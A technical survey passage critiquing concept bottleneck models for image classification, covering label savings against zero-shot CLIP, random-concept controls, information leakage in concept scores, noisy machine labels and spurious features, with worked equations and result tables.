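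Even the small saving is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues used the development set both for tuning and for choosing which version of each trained model to keep. The count of one or two images per class doesn't include that set's labels.

The saving in labelled data may come more from LaBo's starting weights than from its bottleneck. With 50 phrases per class, a task with 100 classes has 5,000 concepts, enough to span a 768-dimensional embedding, so the bottleneck alone may not restrict what a linear head can fit. The starting weights link each phrase to its own class, and they mattered most when labels were scarce. LaBo also keeps all its weights positive, which limits what the head can fit.

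In *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a language model describes every class using the same list of attributes, such as colour and shape, and a fixed rule makes each class's score depend only on its own descriptions. With 37 attributes for each of CUB's 200 classes, the head has 200 × 37 = 7,400 weights. A linear probe on a 512-dimensional embedding has 102,400, and a head that let every class use all 7,400 descriptions would have 1.48 million. Because all classes share the attributes, the method can also set weights for a class with no labelled images by averaging the weights of other classes, counting them more heavily the more similar their names are.

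A bottleneck with poorly suited concepts can make learning from few labels much harder. Yang and colleagues also tested CompDL, a CBM whose concepts human experts designed, on CUB with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. With one image per class, CompDL reached 13.6% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the linear probe and 35.1% for LaBo. With all the images, it was still behind at 52.6%, compared with 75.5% for the probe and 71.8% for LaBo.

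On CUB with five images per class, LaBo and the probe scored almost the same, at 55.7% and 55.4%. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar put the crossover at about ten images per class. The two experiments used different concepts, but a tuned baseline would be expected to catch up with fewer images.

### A classifier that needs no labels

CLIP can also classify images from the class names alone (zero-shot classification). On CIFAR-10, Radford and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies of 91.6% for ViT-B/16 and 96.2% for the larger ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32, the model in the CIFAR-10 experiments above, gets about 91%. Training a CBM on 40 labelled images therefore improves on using no labels only if the CBM's accuracy is above about 91%.

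Comparing the CBM with a zero-shot classifier is fair because both use the class names. The prompt used to get concepts from GPT-4 contains those names, so anyone who can build such a CBM can also build the zero-shot classifier. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar don't include a zero-shot classifier.

With only one or two labelled images per class, both LaBo and the linear probe are less accurate on average than zero-shot CLIP. Gong and colleagues measured an average zero-shot accuracy of 69.7% on the same 11 datasets, with the same version of CLIP. Replacing the class names with descriptions from a language model, a method called CuPL, raised it to 71.7%, about what LaBo reaches with four images per class.

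The averages combine tasks with very different results. Zero-shot accuracy was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1% on textures, 58.2% on skin lesions and 31.8% on aircraft models. A linear probe with all the labels reached 64.0% on aircraft, so labelled images could improve accuracy much more there than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a poor test for a useful saving in labelled data because CLIP already does so well on it without labels.

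Gong and colleagues build the zero-shot classifier into their CBM by initializing its head with the text embeddings of the class names, then train the head on labelled images. With one to 16 images per class, their CBM beat LaBo by 5.0 points on average. But before any training its accuracy was already 69.7%, 6.4 points above LaBo's with one image per class. Its hundreds of concepts also exclude very little of the embedding, so the initialization is a more likely explanation for the gain than the bottleneck.

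An ordinary linear probe can start from the same place. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) describes this as the standard few-shot setting: a text prompt supplies the first classifier, and labelled images refine it. With squared error, one simple way to do this is to choose the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · zᵢ)² + λ‖w − w₀‖²

where w₀ is the vector of zero-shot weights, suitably scaled. Ordinary ridge pulls the weights towards zero, while this version pulls them towards w₀. If λ is large, the classifier stays close to the zero-shot one, and if λ is small, it follows the labelled images. Gong and colleagues compare their few-shot results only with LaBo, so they don't show whether the concepts add anything to such a probe.

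The same 2026 paper provides evidence that reducing the embedding's dimension can save labels without any concepts. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest average embedding, using no text, both before and after a projection based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The accuracies below are for CLIP ViT-B/16, in percent.

| Images per class | Original embedding | After projection |
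|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| 8 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
| 16 | 73.5 | 77.5 |

Four images per class with the projected embedding work as well as eight with the original. A CBM also uses a reduced version of the embedding, so part of its saving in labelled data might come from the reduction rather than from the meaning of its concepts.

### Savings that depend on concept labels

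The older CBMs needed people to label the concepts as well as the task, so training on fewer examples did not necessarily mean less labelling. Koh and colleagues tested data efficiency in 2020 on 36,369 knee X-rays. The task was to grade the severity of arthritis, and the concepts were ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A CBM trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as a standard network trained on all of it.

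There was no such saving on CUB. The standard network and the jointly trained CBM were more accurate at every training set size than the CBMs that learned their two stages separately. When data were scarce, the joint CBM was only slightly more accurate than the standard network.

One reason for the difference may be that radiologists use those ten signs to decide the grade, so the concepts leave out very little. Koh and colleagues also analyse a linear model in which the concepts fully cover the task, apart from noise. For large samples, they compare the excess error of a CBM with that of a standard model, meaning the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable:

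(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 500 input dimensions and σ_C² a tenth of σ_Y², the ratio is at most 0.11. Excess error in linear regression falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the CBM would need about a ninth as many examples. If the two variances are equal, the limit rises to 0.51, or about half as many examples.

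Concept labels on CUB are noisy because they are set by majority vote for each species, so a photograph can be labelled with a feature that is hidden in it. The knee X-rays have separate concept labels for each image.

Although the CBM used only a quarter as many X-rays as the standard network, it used about 2.75 times as many labels, because each X-ray needed ten concept labels as well as a grade. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra labelling can still be worthwhile in medicine, where getting a new image may require an invasive procedure and a doctor who is already looking at an image can add labels with little extra work.

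In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) test hybrid models that use both concept predictions and other information from the image. They tuned the training settings separately for each model and training-set size, which makes their comparison fairer than most. The hybrid models were generally more accurate than a standard network and an ordinary CBM, especially with little data. The results are averaged over three runs at each of six training-set sizes on CUB, and over ten runs with 50 to 250 images per class on synthetic images of shapes.

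Because information can bypass the bottleneck, these experiments test whether concept labels help to train a network, not whether restricting the network to concepts reduces the number of class labels it needs. The extra accuracy on CUB can hardly have come from recognising the concepts well, because in about half of the test images, every concept-based model got at least 15 of the 112 attributes wrong.

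In the synthetic pictures, a pair of shapes such as "triangle and rectangle" defines the class, and the concepts are other properties, including colour, size and stripes. In the main experiments, each concept had its usual value for the class in 98% of the pictures. Learning the concepts therefore helped because they were correlated with the class, and they would mislead the model if that correlation changed. When the concepts were unrelated to the class, the hybrids did no worse than the standard network.

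### A fairer test

To test for a saving in class labels, researchers should give every method the same labels and class names. For a CBM with concepts from a language model, the test could work like this:

1. Set a total number of labels, N, and count every label that helps to select concepts, tune settings or decide when to stop training. The CBM can use the same labels for selection and for training its head, but no others. Test labels don't count, provided they influence none of these decisions.
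2. Give the embedding classifier a ridge or logistic penalty and choose its strength by cross-validation within the N labels. Tune the CBM's head in the same way.
3. Add a zero-shot classifier and a probe that starts from its weights. A probe on the first k principal components of unlabelled images would show what reducing the embedding achieves without concepts, and a set of k random words would test whether the meaning of the concepts matters.
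4. Draw at least ten training samples at each N and run every method on the same ones. Repeat the concept selection for each sample.
5. Test a range of sizes that includes values well below and above both k and d. Report how many labels each method needs to reach a given accuracy, as well as the accuracies themselves.

Using the same samples for both methods makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose each method's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of four points from sample to sample. With ten separate samples per method, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. If both methods use the same ten samples and their accuracies have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

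Repeating the concept selection also matters, because if all ten runs use one fixed concept set, the error bars reflect only random variation in training the head. They leave out the chance that another sample, or another answer from the language model, would have produced a worse set.

Cross-validation doesn't work with only one image per class, because holding an image out removes its class from training. Researchers then have to use other datasets to choose the strength of the penalty, and they should fix it before they look at any results.

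## Checking that concept scores measure what they name

A test of a CBM needs a comparison with random words because a CBM can be accurate even when its concepts mean nothing. The head receives only the concept scores, not the concept names, and with enough scores it can often recover the original embedding.

### How random concepts recover a classifier

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the recovery result mentioned earlier by building such a head. They assume that the embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional embedding space. Every embedding then has the form z = Ub, where b is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are m fixed directions. They also assume that the classifier to recover is linear, with weights W. The random concepts are the rows of a k × d matrix G, whose entries come from a normal distribution. The construction has three steps:

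1. The concept scores are Gz = (GU)b. If k is at least m, the columns of GU are linearly independent with probability 1.
2. The pseudoinverse of GU therefore recovers b exactly, as (GU)†Gz.
3. Multiplying b by U gives back the embedding z, and multiplying z by W gives the original classifier's output.

Each step is a matrix multiplication, so a single linear head with weights WU(GU)† can do all three at once.

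Suppose an embedding has three entries, (e, s, e + s), where e describes the ears and s the setting. The third entry is the sum of the other two, so m is 2. Two arbitrary concept vectors, (1, −1, 2) and (2, 2, −1), give the scores 3e + s and e + s. Half the difference between these scores is e, so a head with weights of +½ and −½ recovers e exactly, even though both scores mix ears with setting.

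Real embeddings may lie near a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for manifolds, a known result about random projections. Under this lemma, the number of projections needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with d. A linear head may no longer approximate the original classifier well, but a flexible one still could.

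An earlier theorem does without the subspace. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, considered a linear classifier with weights w and asked how well a linear head on k random concepts can imitate its output. The expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

and zero if k ≥ d, where λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. The factor 1 − k/d is the share of w's squared length that the span of k random directions misses on average.

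### What random words achieve

If embeddings varied equally in every direction, a small set of random concepts would predict the target poorly. Fifty random concepts in a 512-dimensional embedding would capture about 10% of the target, so the misspecification ε would be 0.90. By the exact risk formula, a CBM trained on 400 noiseless labels would have a risk of 1.03, slightly worse than always predicting zero. The 50 concepts with ε = 0.2 in the earlier example had a risk of 0.23.

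Belkin and colleagues also contrast choosing variables at random with choosing the most useful ones first. One of their examples has 100 variables, with the squared weight of the jth proportional to 1/j². The ten best variables carry about 95% of the total squared weight, while ten random ones carry 10% on average.

The gap is much smaller on real images. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) compared equal numbers of random dictionary phrases and concepts chosen by LaBo's method, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and averaging three runs. The table below gives accuracies in percent. The last column shows how much of the accuracy difference between the random set and the linear probe is closed by the curated set.

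| Dataset | Concepts | Random | LaBo | Linear probe | Share of gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 94.6 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 | 27% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 35% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 71.7 | 66% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 75.3 | 17% |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy with 60 random phrases is within two points of the accuracy with 60 curated ones. Real embeddings probably vary mostly in a few directions, which even a small random set largely covers. Accuracy is also less sensitive to imprecise predictions than squared error is. On CUB, the curated set leads by 13 points, perhaps because similar birds differ in directions where embeddings vary less.

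These heads learned from full training sets, so this experiment doesn't test the theory's prediction that curated concepts have a larger advantage when labels are scarce.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used random directions instead of random phrases. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a CLIP ResNet-50, and on CUB with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As k grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and published CBMs of the same size were only marginally more accurate. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embeddings from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as k grew, which is what one would expect if the head works by recovering the embedding.

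### What a low ε leaves open

A low ε shows that the concepts span the right directions, but not that their names are right. Swapping the names "floppy ears" and "fine whiskers" in a finished CBM leaves the span, ε, the risk and every prediction unchanged, but makes the explanations wrong.

Comparing curated with random concepts at equal k should be a standard control, since it shows how much of a CBM's accuracy depends on the choice of directions. It works best when k is well below the number of dimensions in which the embeddings actually vary. The random words should go through the same text encoder as the curated ones, because text embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions. The comparison needs several random sets, since some will score well by chance.

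Wang and Paschke summarise the comparison as the curated set's accuracy gain over the random set, divided by the random set's accuracy. This relative gain is 1.9% for LaBo on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on CUB. Their own model arranges the concepts in a decision tree, so each prediction uses only the concepts along one path. Its relative gain on CIFAR-10 is 19.8%, but its accuracy with curated concepts is only 0.7 points above LaBo's. Most of the difference in relative gain comes from accuracy with the random set, which is 76.5% in the tree and 89.2% in an ordinary CBM. It is useful that high accuracy is harder to reach in the tree with meaningless concepts, but a high relative gain doesn't show that the tree's concept scores match their names.

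Srivastava and colleagues suggest limiting how many concepts the head uses per class, and comparing models at an average of five. They call this average the number of effective concepts. The limit makes it harder for the head to reconstruct the embedding, but the head can still choose them from a large pool of concepts. In an isotropic 512-dimensional embedding, one random direction captures 0.2% of a target on average, while the best of 5,000 captures about 3%. The random control should therefore match the curated set in both pool size and limit.

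Even a set that passes this control may have the wrong names, because a useful direction beats a random one whatever it is called.

### Leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the label beyond the concept it names. Suppose all the dogs have floppy ears and none of the cats do, and a detector for floppy ears gives 0.95 to outdoor dogs, 0.90 to indoor dogs, 0.10 to outdoor cats and 0.05 to indoor cats. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector is always right about the ears. But within each species, the score is 0.05 higher outdoors, so it also reveals the setting. A decision tree could use this difference directly, and a linear head could use it if another score let it subtract the part that comes from the ears.

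Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the way CBMs are trained. Let C_j be the true value of a concept, Z_j its score and X the image. Training makes the mutual information I(Z_j; C_j) large, so that the score contains everything about the concept. Nothing in the objective stops the score from containing more. To rule that out, one would also need

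I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

which means that once the concept's true value is known, the score reveals nothing further about the image. The floppy-ears detector meets the first requirement but fails the second. In the worst case a score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

Leakage is especially likely when the concepts don't fully determine the label. If the two stages are learned jointly, training favours concept scores that carry some of the missing information, because they lower the label error. Leakage makes accuracy a misleading way to compare CBMs, because a model that leaks can be more accurate than one that doesn't.

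CLIP-based scores can leak information about an image's setting, even without any training. The similarity between an image and "floppy ears" depends on the embedding of the whole image, so a lawn or a sofa can change it a little. Many scores together can reveal a lot about the setting even though a single score may reveal little, and the recovery argument is the extreme case.

Leakage also interferes with corrections. When a person changes "floppy ears" from yes to no, the model needs a new score, but "no" doesn't specify one. In the usual workaround, which Almudévar and colleagues describe, "no" becomes the 5th percentile of the observed scores and "yes" becomes the 95th. If the score also carries information about the setting, the correction overwrites that too.

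Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each score towards a value determined only by the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are +3 and −3, and under their assumptions the penalty reduces to the squared distance from the target. The penalty therefore pulls the scores for indoor and outdoor dogs with floppy ears towards the same value. The method needs the true concept value for every training image, so it doesn't apply directly to CBMs that take their concepts from CLIP. Another approach rounds each score to yes or no before passing it to the head. This removes the small differences in the example, but if a detector wrongly reports floppy ears mainly on outdoor cats, its mistakes would still give the head information about the setting.

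### What noisy scores do to the head

Leaky scores contain too much information, while noisy ones obscure the information they should contain. Suppose the label is y = wx*, where x* is the true strength of a concept, and the head sees only x = x* + u. If the error u is independent of x*, least squares with plenty of data gives the coefficient

ŵ = Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = w · σ*² / (σ*² + σ_u²)

where σ*² is the variance of the true concept and σ_u² is the variance of the error. The error adds to the denominator but not to the numerator, so the coefficient shrinks towards zero. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, it is 1/1.5, or two thirds of its true size. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give this attenuation factor in their discussion of imperfect concept scores, but they print the signal term without its square. The two versions agree only when the signal variance is 1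 (or 0).

The smaller coefficient is the right one for predicting from noisy scores. If w = 1, its squared error in this example is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the true coefficient. Accuracy falls because the noise removes information, which affects the head much as extra misspecification would. But the smaller coefficient understates how much the concept matters, and it is too small if someone later replaces the noisy scores with correct values or scores from a better detector.

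The error can also change the weights of other concepts. Suppose a second score, measured without error, has variance 1 and a correlation of ρ with the true value of the first, which also has variance 1. Solving the two least-squares equations gives

ŵ₁ = w₁ (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + σ_u²)

ŵ₂ = w₂ + ρ (w₁ − ŵ₁)

The second concept takes over part of the weight that the first one loses. Suppose the noisy concept is "floppy ears", with a true weight of 1, and the other is "outdoors", with a true weight of 0. If their correlation is 0.6 and the noise variance is still 0.5, "floppy ears" gets a weight of 0.56 and "outdoors" gets 0.26. The head relies on the setting, even though the setting doesn't affect the label, because it helps predict the ears that the detector measures badly.

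Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar state that noise in any one score distorts all the coefficients. In the formula, this depends on correlation, and the second weight stays at its true value when ρ is 0.

### Random and systematic errors in concept labels

A label-free CBM trains its concept detectors on labels from another model, such as CLIP, and those labels contain mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Let c*(x) be the true concept value for an image, c̃(x) the machine's label and z the embedding. They call a detector faithful if it minimises the expected concept error on the images of the task. For a linear or logistic detector trained without a penalty, this happens exactly when

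E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) z] = 0

The labelling errors must average to zero when multiplied by each entry of the embedding. In least squares, the weights depend on the labels only through the average product of label and embedding, so errors that cancel in that average leave the weights unchanged. If the machine reports a boat in every image that contains water, the errors don't cancel, and the boat detector learns to respond to water.

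Flipping a quarter of all yes-or-no labels at random doesn't meet the condition exactly. Errors can only turn a true "yes" into "no" or the reverse, so they are correlated with the concept. For least squares, this halves the spread of the scores around 0.5 but leaves the direction the same, so a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the same answers.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. They measured accuracy with a learned head and with a fixed head that applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Only the learned head can adapt to wrong scores. In the table, DINOv3 is another vision model, and Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects from text descriptions.

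| What the concept detectors learned from | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with a learned head | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on pictures from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels on abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP's labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3's labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
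| Grounding DINO's labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned heads are almost perfectly accurate in every row, so their accuracy doesn't reveal the faulty detectors. When the label errors are random, the detectors match only 75% of their training labels but 98% of the true labels. With Grounding DINO's labels, concept accuracy is 0.85, but the correct rule does little better than guessing, which would score 0.03. Most concepts are probably absent from most pictures, so a detector that usually outputs "absent" has high concept accuracy. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, but these pictures are of geometric shapes on white backgrounds, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on birds.

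### Metrics for wrong concept scores

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two measures for machine-made concept labels, the average size of the labelling error and the absolute correlation between the error and each entry of the embedding. A concept is suspect when both are large. On the first 50 CUB concepts, the errors of all three labelling models were significantly correlated with the embeddings.

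The correlation measure is a poor way to choose a labelling model. On Elements, it averages 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. But with the correct rule, Grounding DINO's detectors were by far the worst of the three.

They also report the cosine similarity between each learned concept direction and the direction learned from true labels. This measure can fail in the opposite way, by giving accurate detectors a low score. For the detectors trained with 25% random label errors, the similarity averages 0.02, though their concept accuracy is 0.98. Two directions can produce similar predictions on all real images and still be nearly at right angles if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the embeddings hardly vary.

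Measures of leakage don't replace these checks. On Elements, the leakage measure NICC (lower is better) was 0.56 with perfect detectors, because the learned head still used extra information in the scores. It was 0.41 with the detectors trained on abstract patterns, so choosing a model by NICC would favour the detectors that were wrong about the concepts.

### Detectors trained on other images

Some CBMs learn their concepts from a separate dataset with true labels, as in the post-hoc method that fits a boundary between images with and without stripes. "Striped" means the same thing everywhere, but a striped texture sample may look quite different from a striped bird. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation to estimate the damage:

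error on the task ≤ error on the other dataset + ½D + Ω + λ

D measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω allows for the limited number of samples, and λ is the combined error of the detector that does best on both sets together. To estimate D, one trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If its error rate is q, D is about 2(1 − 2q), so D is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (q = 0.5) and 1.8 when it is wrong 5% of the time.

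In the second case, the bound allows an extra error of 0.9 when the largest possible average error is 1, so it barely limits the actual error. The estimate of D is more useful for ranking datasets. Across pairs of image sources in Elements, its correlation with the change in the detectors' error between sources was above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden, a general dataset with concept labels. Computing D requires no concept labels for the task's own images.

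It can still mislead in both directions. A difference in background could make two datasets easy to tell apart without affecting a detector for stripes. Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat λ as negligible because the concept has the same meaning in both datasets, but a single linear detector must also be able to recognise the concept in both.

### Learning correct concepts from few labels

Fokkema and colleagues offer a guarantee for matching named concepts to variables found without labels. It holds only if the variables have been found correctly and are almost uncorrelated.

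After fitting a regression for each concept, the method finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight, so that two concepts can't claim the same variable. The matching is correct with high probability if each true coefficient is more than twice the error bound. That bound grows quickly with correlation. If no correlation exceeds 1/(14a), for some a above 1, the number of labels needed is proportional to c², where

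c = 1 + 24 / (7(a − 1))

Allowing correlations of up to 0.065 instead of 0.036 multiplies the required number of labels by about 63.

In the experiments, the number of labels needed depended heavily on which method first found the variables. On synthetic data with ten variables, the linear version made no matching errors with 20 labelled examples when one method was used. With another method, it mismatched 41% of the variables with 20 examples and 20% with 100.

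A correct match doesn't guarantee an accurate score. On rendered 3D scenes, the share of wrong matches fell from 49% with 10 labelled examples to 3% with 100 and zero with 1,000. But the matched variables explained only 38% of the concepts' variance with 100 examples and 44% with 10,000. A more flexible regression raised the 44% to 55%.

CLIP embeddings don't come with the variables already separated in this way, so the guarantee doesn't cover CBMs built on them. A modest number of labels is still enough to check a concept detector directly. If a person marks whether a concept is present in 100 random images and the detector is right on 85, the standard error of that accuracy is about 3.6 points. For a concept that appears in only 10% of images, a detector that always answers "absent" is 90% accurate, so the check should measure accuracy separately for images with and without the concept.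 It should also include extra images that contain the concept, because a random 100 would have only about ten.

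## Keeping spurious features out of the concept set

A CBM used in new settings should not base its predictions on the setting. Leaving out concepts such as "indoors" is an obvious precaution, but a score named "floppy ears" can also vary with the setting. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's Theorem 2 links the risk to the angle between the directions for the concept and the setting.

### Theorem 2 and omitted variables

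In a training set of outdoor dogs and indoor cats, the setting is a confounder, a variable related to both the concept score and the label. Let c be the direction of a single concept and s₁, …, s_m the directions of the confounders. Theorem 2 states that if least squares predicts the label from that one concept score, the bias in its weight satisfies

‖Bias‖ ∝ ‖(⟨c, s₁⟩, …, ⟨c, s_m⟩)‖

and that the bias is zero if and only if c is at right angles to every confounder.

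The argument rests on omitted-variable bias, a standard result in statistics. Suppose the label is y = αx + γt + noise, where x is the concept score and t is the strength of the confounder, both measured from their averages. A regression that includes only x gives it the weight

Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = α + γ · Cov(x, t) / Var(x)

The last ratio is the slope from regressing t on x. If outdoor photos tend to have higher ear scores, the ear score partly predicts the setting, so its weight includes part of γ. With α = 1, γ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.4, the weight is 1.2 instead of 1.

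The proof then sets this slope equal to ⟨c, s⟩. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the slope is actually

cᵀΣs / cᵀΣc

For a unit-length concept vector, this equals ⟨c, s⟩ when the embeddings are isotropic, but generally not when they aren't. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar list isotropy as an assumption of Theorem 1 but not of Theorem 2.

The "only if" part also fails with several confounders, because their effects can cancel. If two confounders each overlap with the concept by 0.3 and have effects of +1 and −1 on the label, the bias is zero even though the norm in the theorem is 0.42.

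A biased weight does not always reduce accuracy. With one centred concept score and two balanced classes, weights of 1 and 1.2 classify every image the same way, because only the sign of the prediction determines the class. Bias matters more with several concepts, because it changes their weights relative to one another.

### Overlap and correlation

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined embeddings from ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use. Before they are scaled to length one, these embeddings are clearly not isotropic, because some of the 512 entries vary much more than others, many entries are correlated, and the embeddings are centred well away from the origin.

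The shifted centre also affects comparisons between phrases. The length of the average text vector is 1.03 times the typical distance between a text vector and that average, so two unrelated captions should have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. "Floppy ears" and "indoors" are therefore unlikely to be at right angles, even if they are unrelated. Subtracting the average text vector from both would remove the shared part. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) likewise concludes that cosine similarity alone can't fully capture how meanings are related.

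A biased training set causes a more basic problem. Even if ears and setting had perpendicular directions and were uncorrelated across all photos on the web, they would be strongly correlated in a training set of dogs photographed outdoors and cats photographed indoors. The choice of photos changes the correlation without changing the angle between the directions.

In their cat and dog experiments, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar checked by hand that no concept described the setting. They also report that the concepts' overlaps with "indoor" and "outdoor" had an average norm of 0.80, which they call small compared with an average norm of 1.65 for the similarity between concepts. The two norms don't seem comparable, because a norm grows with the number of entries. Each overlap lies between 0 and 1 after min-max scaling, so two overlaps have a norm of at most 1.41, and a norm of 1.65 needs at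 least three. If the 1.65 covers more than eight concepts, a typical concept overlaps more with "indoor" and "outdoor" than with another concept.

### Two features, one of them spurious

Suppose the task is to label photos of dogs as +1 and photos of cats as −1, with equal numbers of each. The core feature, ears, is the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature, the setting, is +1 outdoors and −1 indoors. It agrees with the label in 95% of training photos but only 5% of test photos. The table shows the accuracy of a least-squares classifier trained on plenty of data.

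| What the head uses | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core and setting | 95% | 5% |
| Core only | 84% | 84% |
| One concept: core + ½ setting | 92% | 70% |
| One concept: core − ½ setting | 70% | 92% |
| Both of these concepts | 95% | 5% |

With both features available, least squares gives the core a weight of 0.16 and the setting a weight of 0.76, because the setting predicts the label more reliably in training. At test time the setting usually predicts the wrong label, and the core's weight is too small to correct the error.

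A head with the single concept "core + ½ setting" can't do this because it can only rescale the whole score, so the setting always counts half as much as the core. Accuracy falls from 92% to 70%, which is still much better than 5%.

Adding the concept "core − ½ setting" removes that protection. Half the sum of the two scores is the core, and their difference is the setting, so the head can reconstruct both features. Weights of 0.84 and −0.68 on the two concepts give the same classifier as before, with 5% test accuracy. Each concept's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.45 with the setting, whether or not the other concept is in the set. Checking concepts one at a time therefore can't distinguish the set with 70% test accuracy from the set with 5%.

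A set of concepts would be safe if each had exactly zero overlap with the setting, because any combination of them would also have zero overlap. Small overlaps don't guarantee this. For example, subtracting "core − 0.1 setting" from "core + 0.1 setting" leaves 0.2 setting, so unpenalised least squares on these two concepts still reconstructs the setting and still fails.

A ridge penalty helps in this case because extracting the setting from such small differences requires large weights, about 3.9 and −3.7. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error raises test accuracy from 5% to 80%. When the overlap is ½, the same penalty raises accuracy only to 12%. Reducing each concept's overlap is therefore worthwhile, but only with a penalty.

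### Biased weights within the concept span

Even when the head can't reconstruct the setting, it can still give more weight to concepts that vary with the setting. Suppose the ear score is again the label plus unit noise, and the collar score is the label plus the setting plus its own unit noise. No combination of the two scores isolates the setting, but least squares gives the collar score a weight of 0.32 and the ear score only 0.20. If the collar score didn't include the setting, both weights would be 0.33.

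Training accuracy is 97%, and test accuracy is 72%. Weighting the two scores equally would raise test accuracy to 77%, so the biased weights lower it by five points. Using the ear score alone would raise it to 84%, so including the collar score, even at equal weight, lowers it by another seven points.

Even with a perfect detector, the collar score could depend on the setting if more animals wore collars outdoors than indoors. The score would then correctly measure whether an animal wears a collar and still pass the spurious correlation to the head. Checking that concept names describe the animal doesn't find such concepts.

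### Scores that depend on the wrong part of the image

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that human concepts are unlikely to be entangled with spurious features, because people have encountered those concepts in many different circumstances. This may be true of a person's idea of floppy ears, but a detector trained to recognize floppy ears can learn a different feature from its training images.

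CLIP often has trouble telling whether a concept is present or merely suggested by other things. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares CLIP's scores for images with and without a concept and reports that the images without it score higher 40–50% of the time. Random scores would make this error about half the time.

The same problem affects CBMs that learn from concept labels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score. On the CUB bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. They warn that saliency methods may not suit CBMs, so these maps alone are weak evidence.

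*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested the scores more directly by blacking out parts of the bird. Hiding the part that a concept describes changed an ordinary CBM's score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a label-free CBM, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. Some of the change in both cases may come from the black patch itself, which is unusual, but if a score depended mainly on the right part, hiding that part should change it clearly more.

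The concept labels may explain much of this. Because they are the same for every bird of a species, a detector can predict the label for tail colour by recognising the species from its head. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these species-level labels with the original annotations of each photo and found that the two agree for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. One reason for the mismatch is that males and females of the same species can look different.

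They then built a CBM that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could see exactly where the evidence was. With species-level labels, the patch was close to the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, and the model often used the head to predict the colour or pattern of other parts. With labels for each photo, this fell to 59% for head concepts and rose to 46% for body concepts, though tails and legs stayed below 10%. Restricting the model to small patches doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones.

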